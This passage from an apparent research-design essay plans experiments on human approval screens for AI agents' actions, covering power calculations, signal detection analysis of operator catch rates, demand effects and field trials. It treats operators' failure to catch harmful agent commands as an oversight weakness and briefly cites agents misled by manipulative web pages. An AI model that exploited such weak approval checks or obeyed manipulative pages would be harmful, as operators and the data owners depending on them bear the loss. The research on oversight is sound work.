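A study has 80 per cent power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For a catch rate that rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of people in each compared group at 5 per cent significance is

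*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

If *p*₁ is 13.6 per cent, the rate among Anthropic's testers, and *p*₂ is 25 per cent, *n* is 187. To detect a change of *d* standard deviations in a rating, *n* must be 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*², or about 175 when *d* is 0.3. If the rating does not actually change, an *n* of 175 would usually be enough to rule out a fall of 0.3 standard deviations.

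| Question | People per compared group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Does the catch rate rise from 13.6 to 25 per cent? | 187 | 374 |
| Does the responsibility rating change by 0.3 standard deviations? | 175 | 350 |
| Does the consequence prompt pass all four parts of the decision rule? | About 270 | About 540 |
| Does batching lower the catch rate by less than 5 points? | About 980 | About 1,960 |
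| Does the benefit of consequences differ by 11.4 points between single and batched approval? | About 374 in each of four groups | About 1,500 |

To test the consequence prompt, the researchers compare the two groups that had it with the two that didn't. They regroup the same people to test batching, so each comparison uses every participant.

The decision rule needs more people because a good prompt can fail any of the rule's four parts by chance. With 187 people per group, such a prompt would pass the catch-rate part 80 per cent of the time and the whole rule less often. The figure of 270 assumes that the prompt raises the catch rate to 25 per cent and leaves the other outcomes unchanged, that the four results are independent, and that people's false-refusal rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Recruiting 600 people, 150 for each group, would allow for losing one in ten.

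A sample of 540 people is far too small to show that batching approvals is safe. Even if batching made no significant difference, the catch rate could still have fallen by more than 5 points. A company would need almost 2,000 people to rule out a drop that large.

Testing whether consequences help more in a batch than in single prompts means testing an interaction, where the effect of one choice depends on the other. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, because researchers have to estimate the benefit separately in each half of the sample and then subtract one noisy estimate from the other. Interactions are often smaller than overall effects, and an interaction half the size of the overall effect would take about 6,000 people to detect. Most teams should report the estimated interaction with its interval and not base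 a decision on it.

### Poor discrimination or a habit of saying yes

Operators can miss harmful actions because they can't tell them from safe ones, or because they rarely refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each prompt produces some amount of suspicion, usually more if the action is harmful, and that people refuse when their suspicion passes a threshold.

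Let *H* be the share of harmful actions that people refuse, *F* the share of safe actions that they refuse, and *z* the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

Discrimination, *d*′, measures how well people distinguish harmful actions from safe ones, and is zero when they refuse both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures reluctance to refuse. It is zero when people favor neither approving nor refusing, and rises as they become more inclined to approve.

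Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused safe commands, but users refuse 3 per cent of prompts in everyday work. Combining that figure with the testers' catch rate mixes two groups of people, so the result is only an illustration. It gives *z*(0.136) = −1.10 and *z*(0.03) = −1.88, so *d*′ is about 0.78 and *c* about 1.49. Discrimination is weak, and the tendency to say yes is strong. An interface could raise the catch rate to 50 per cent by changing either one:

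| | Harmful actions refused | Safe actions refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.6% | 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| People refuse more readily | 50% | 22% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| People discriminate better | 50% | 0.1% | 2.98 | 1.49 |

A red banner might produce results like those in the middle row, where operators refuse more than a fifth of the safe actions and probably turn the prompts off within a week. A good consequence prompt should produce the results in the last row.

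A high criterion doesn't prove that people click without thinking. In this illustration, operators refuse only when the evidence favours harm by about 3.2 to one (*e* raised to the power *d*′ × *c*). If one prompt in 51 is harmful, that is the sensible threshold for someone who thinks approving a harmful prompt is about 16 times as bad as refusing a safe one. The same threshold would be reckless with a live database but reasonable for a tester whose mistakes do no damage.

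The figures also describe the group, not individual operators. Suppose 11 per cent of operators recognise every harmful command, and the rest refuse 3 per cent of all commands at random. Together they would refuse 13.7 per cent of the harmful commands and about 3 per cent of the safe ones, almost exactly the illustrative rates. The group's *d*′ would suggest weak discrimination, even though each operator discriminates either perfectly or not at all. With one planted action per person, only reading times and explanations could reveal this split.

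Hossain and colleagues report enough to calculate both quantities for their four approval screens:

| Screen | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence preview | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with more information refused more readily and also seem to have discriminated better, though the evidence for better discrimination is weaker. Between the bare prompt and the preview, the criterion fell by about four standard errors, while *d*′ rose by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance by the usual standard. Both calculations treat all the decisions as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. If people with the bare prompt had adopted the criterion of those with the preview,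 they would have caught about 67 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 21 per cent of the harmless ones. Much of the preview's advantage in the catch rate could therefore come from caution.

### Guessing the purpose, and getting used to the screen

Participants may work out what the researchers hope to find and behave accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Showing "Deletes 3,412 customers" on the screen strongly hints that the study is about noticing deletions. Questions about responsibility are an even stronger hint, so the researchers ask them only after all 40 decisions. Telling participants that product descriptions are the main task also helps hide the study's purpose. The researchers can check whether the results hold among people who guessed the purpose wrong in the fifth step, though people who guessed correctly may also be more attentive.

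Demand effects probably distort the ratings most, since few people want to tell a researcher that they don't feel responsible. People are less likely to give up part of a bonus just to make a good impression, but £2 is little enough that some may do it anyway.

A new screen also gets attention because it is new. A one-hour experiment can't separate this effect from the value of the information, and in the brain-scanning study of security warnings, responses faded within a few repetitions. One remedy is to add a group whose command-only prompt has a new layout and colours but no new information. If that group also catches more harm, part of the benefit is novelty. Another remedy is to measure the effect after operators have got used to the screen.

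### Testing in a working team

A field test can run for months with operators who could lose real databases. Suppose a company gives half its teams the consequence prompt for eight weeks and preregisters the catch rate in the last two weeks as the main result. An operator who answers 40 prompts a day sees about 800 a month. If the tool plants one harmful prompt in every 400, that operator sees about two a month, so harmful prompts stay rare. But planted threats, like the artificial guns shown to baggage screeners, still make threats more common and may keep people alert. A company that stops planting them after the trial may lose some of the benefit it measured.

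The company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share settings and talk about odd prompts. But teammates resemble one another, so each adds less information than an unrelated person would. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 187 to about 271 people per group.

The analysis needs to keep operators who turn the prompts off in the group the company assigned them to. If 30 per cent bypass the new prompt and the others catch a quarter of harmful actions, the interface catches 17.5 per cent overall. Excluding the operators who bypassed it would raise the figure to 25 per cent and favour designs that drive away operators who dislike them.

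Field tests measure felt responsibility less well than laboratory tests do. After a real loss, operators know who else was involved, what their manager thinks and whether their job is at risk, and this will affect what they say. There will also be too few real losses to compare. It is safer to ask operators a short question each month about one ordinary approval ("If this had gone wrong, how far would it have been your responsibility?"), though this measures how responsible they expect to feel.

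### More responsibility without more control

Suppose the consequence prompt raises felt responsibility by 0.4 standard deviations, but the catch rate stays at 14 per cent and operators gain no power to stop or reverse anything. In most cases, this would weaken accountability and create a moral crumple zone, because operators would accept more blame for harm they are no better at preventing.

The rating for the lost photos helps show how the prompt affected people. If they feel more responsible for the discount codes but not for the photos, the prompt has made them feel answerable for a risk they knowingly accepted, which is fair. If both ratings rise equally, the prompt has made them feel guiltier in general. The drone supervisors who could choose among several useless actions showed how easily this can happen.

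A rise in felt responsibility could also correct an earlier mistake. Operators who could always have stopped every command, but thought of themselves as bystanders, would be right to feel more responsible. The benefit might appear later, when they change the agent's access, as Grigorev did when he stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. A field test should therefore count how often, in the following weeks, operators narrow permissions, report near misses or ask for a backup. If none of these changes, the company should not present the interface as a safety measure or cite approvals as evidence against the operators who gave them.

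The reverse result, in which operators catch more harm but feel less responsible, is easier to accept because the interface still protects the people who depend on the database. Tang and colleagues found that people supervising an agent on manipulative web pages were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks but felt less in control. With such an interface, the company has to name someone else to answer for the harm operators miss, most sensibly whoever chose the interface and the agent's access.
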